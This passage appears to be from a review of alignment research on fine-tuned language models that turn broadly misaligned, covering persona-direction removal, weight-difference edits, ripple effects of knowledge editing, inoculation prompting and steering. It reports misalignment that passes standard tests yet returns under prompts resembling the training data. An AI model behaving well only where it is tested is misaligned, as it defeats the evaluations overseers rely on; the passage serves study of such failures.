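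Nadaf then removed this set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 to 0 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. But bad advice on the subject the model was trained on also fell, from 90 per cent to 0. Nadaf cautions that both results were measured on the same scale, so the second isn't independent evidence. Still, this edit would be too broad for anyone who wanted to keep the narrow behaviour and prevent only its spread.

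Removing the directions was less effective once the model was already misaligned, eliminating only about a third of its misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt had somewhat more success with a single direction taken from the misaligned model itself, which cut its share of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent.

Together, these studies support a shared category for advice datasets, but they don't show that an editor could safely remove the same direction from any misaligned model. Showing that would require checking the direction on each kind of training data.

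### Permanent edits to the weights

Steering lasts only as long as someone applies it, whereas an edit to the weights is permanent. Kwon and colleagues credit Ilharco and colleagues (2022) with the idea of treating the effect of fine-tuning as a vector in the space of weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{ft} - \theta_{pre}, \qquad \theta_{new} = \theta_{pre} + \lambda\tau.$$

A positive $\lambda$ adds the weight changes from fine-tuning to the model, and a negative $\lambda$ subtracts them. For example, researchers can make a model's writing less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting weight changes from the original. The transplants in the Craftax agent were more selective because they replaced only the weights that had changed most.

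If $\tau$ contains several lessons, subtracting all of it removes them all. In three misaligned models, Nadaf therefore tried subtracting only the part of $\tau$ that lay along the persona directions. This part made up 0.3 per cent of the change in weights, and removing it did not reduce broad misalignment. Nadaf also edited the weights so that they could no longer write to those directions. The same amount of steering still caused misalignment, and about 97 per cent of the representation reappeared in the space the edit had cleared. These attempts all used one simple method of translating a direction in the activations into a change in the weights, so another method might work.

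Weight differences don't always combine well either. When Nadaf added together the changes from four kinds of bad data, the sum moved the model less far towards misaligned answers than three of the four changes did alone.

Edits to single facts have a different weakness, which is that the model may not update other facts that depend on the edited one. Suppose we edit a model to believe that a German company has moved its head office to Lisbon. It should then also say that the head office is in Portugal. Researchers call such consequences *ripple effects*. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested them with 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. *MQuAKE* (2023) likewise found that edited models could recall a changed fact but did badly on questions that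 combined it with other facts. Both studies are old for this field, and their numbers may not hold for current models.

An edited goal could have the same problem. An agent edited to fetch bowls instead of cups might go to a bowl and then look for a handle.

### Repairs that depend on the context

Another way to change a model is to retrain it on good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that such a repair can easily seem more complete than it is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code.

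The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to put the answer in a Python template, which resembled the training data. The model trained on data that was 20 per cent insecure code now gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations had the same weakness.

The pattern doesn't depend on code. Another model learned from recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The bad behaviour was still broad, extending well beyond recipes, but the model had tied it to a context.

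Changing the training prompts can cause similar problems. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a statement that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn that its character is bad. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to zero and made the model's answers to coding questions more coherent. Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculation prevents misalignment on standard tests, but system prompts that resembled the inoculation statement brought it back, even when they had the opposite meaning.

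They also revisited the models trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes, which had seemed well behaved in the original study. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code had therefore limited where the misalignment appeared but had not fully prevented it.

### Between too narrow and too broad

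These results suggest a trade-off between reach and precision. Factual edits and retraining on good examples can change the tested cases without changing everything that should follow from them. Removing a whole persona subspace changes much more, but it also removes behaviour the editor might have wanted to keep. Stronger steering usually increases both the intended effect and the spillover, so it doesn't solve the problem.

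Prompting comes closest to avoiding this in the benchmarks. It can specify an exact sentence or a general tone, it carries over well to other languages, and it does relatively little damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that it benefits from the model's existing ability to follow instructions, which would let the model work out where an instruction applies. But prompting can't replace retargeting, because it depends on the model following the instruction and doesn't change how the model behaves without the prompt.

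Some edits to activations and training also work better than most. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's performance on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains, so they didn't come merely from disturbing the model slightly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy that had become misaligned through training on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the steering method. The copy's honesty score rose from 46.2 per cent to at least 74.6 per cent, above the original model's 56.3 per cent. The vector therefore still worked on the misaligned copy, but about half of the misalignment remained.

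Removing directions during training can also be more selective than it was in Nadaf's experiment. Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Drake and Eberstadt describe, blocks chosen directions while the model trains and restores them afterwards. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) had earlier used it to cut the misalignment caused by training on insecure code roughly tenfold in a Qwen coding model. Drake and Eberstadt expect the method to work when a bad persona is a shortcut for learning a task, as with insecure code, and to backfire when the training data are openly harmful. Dubiński and colleagues tested models with prompts that resembled their training data. The same test would show whether concept-ablation fine-tuning prevents the misalignment or only confines it to certain contexts.
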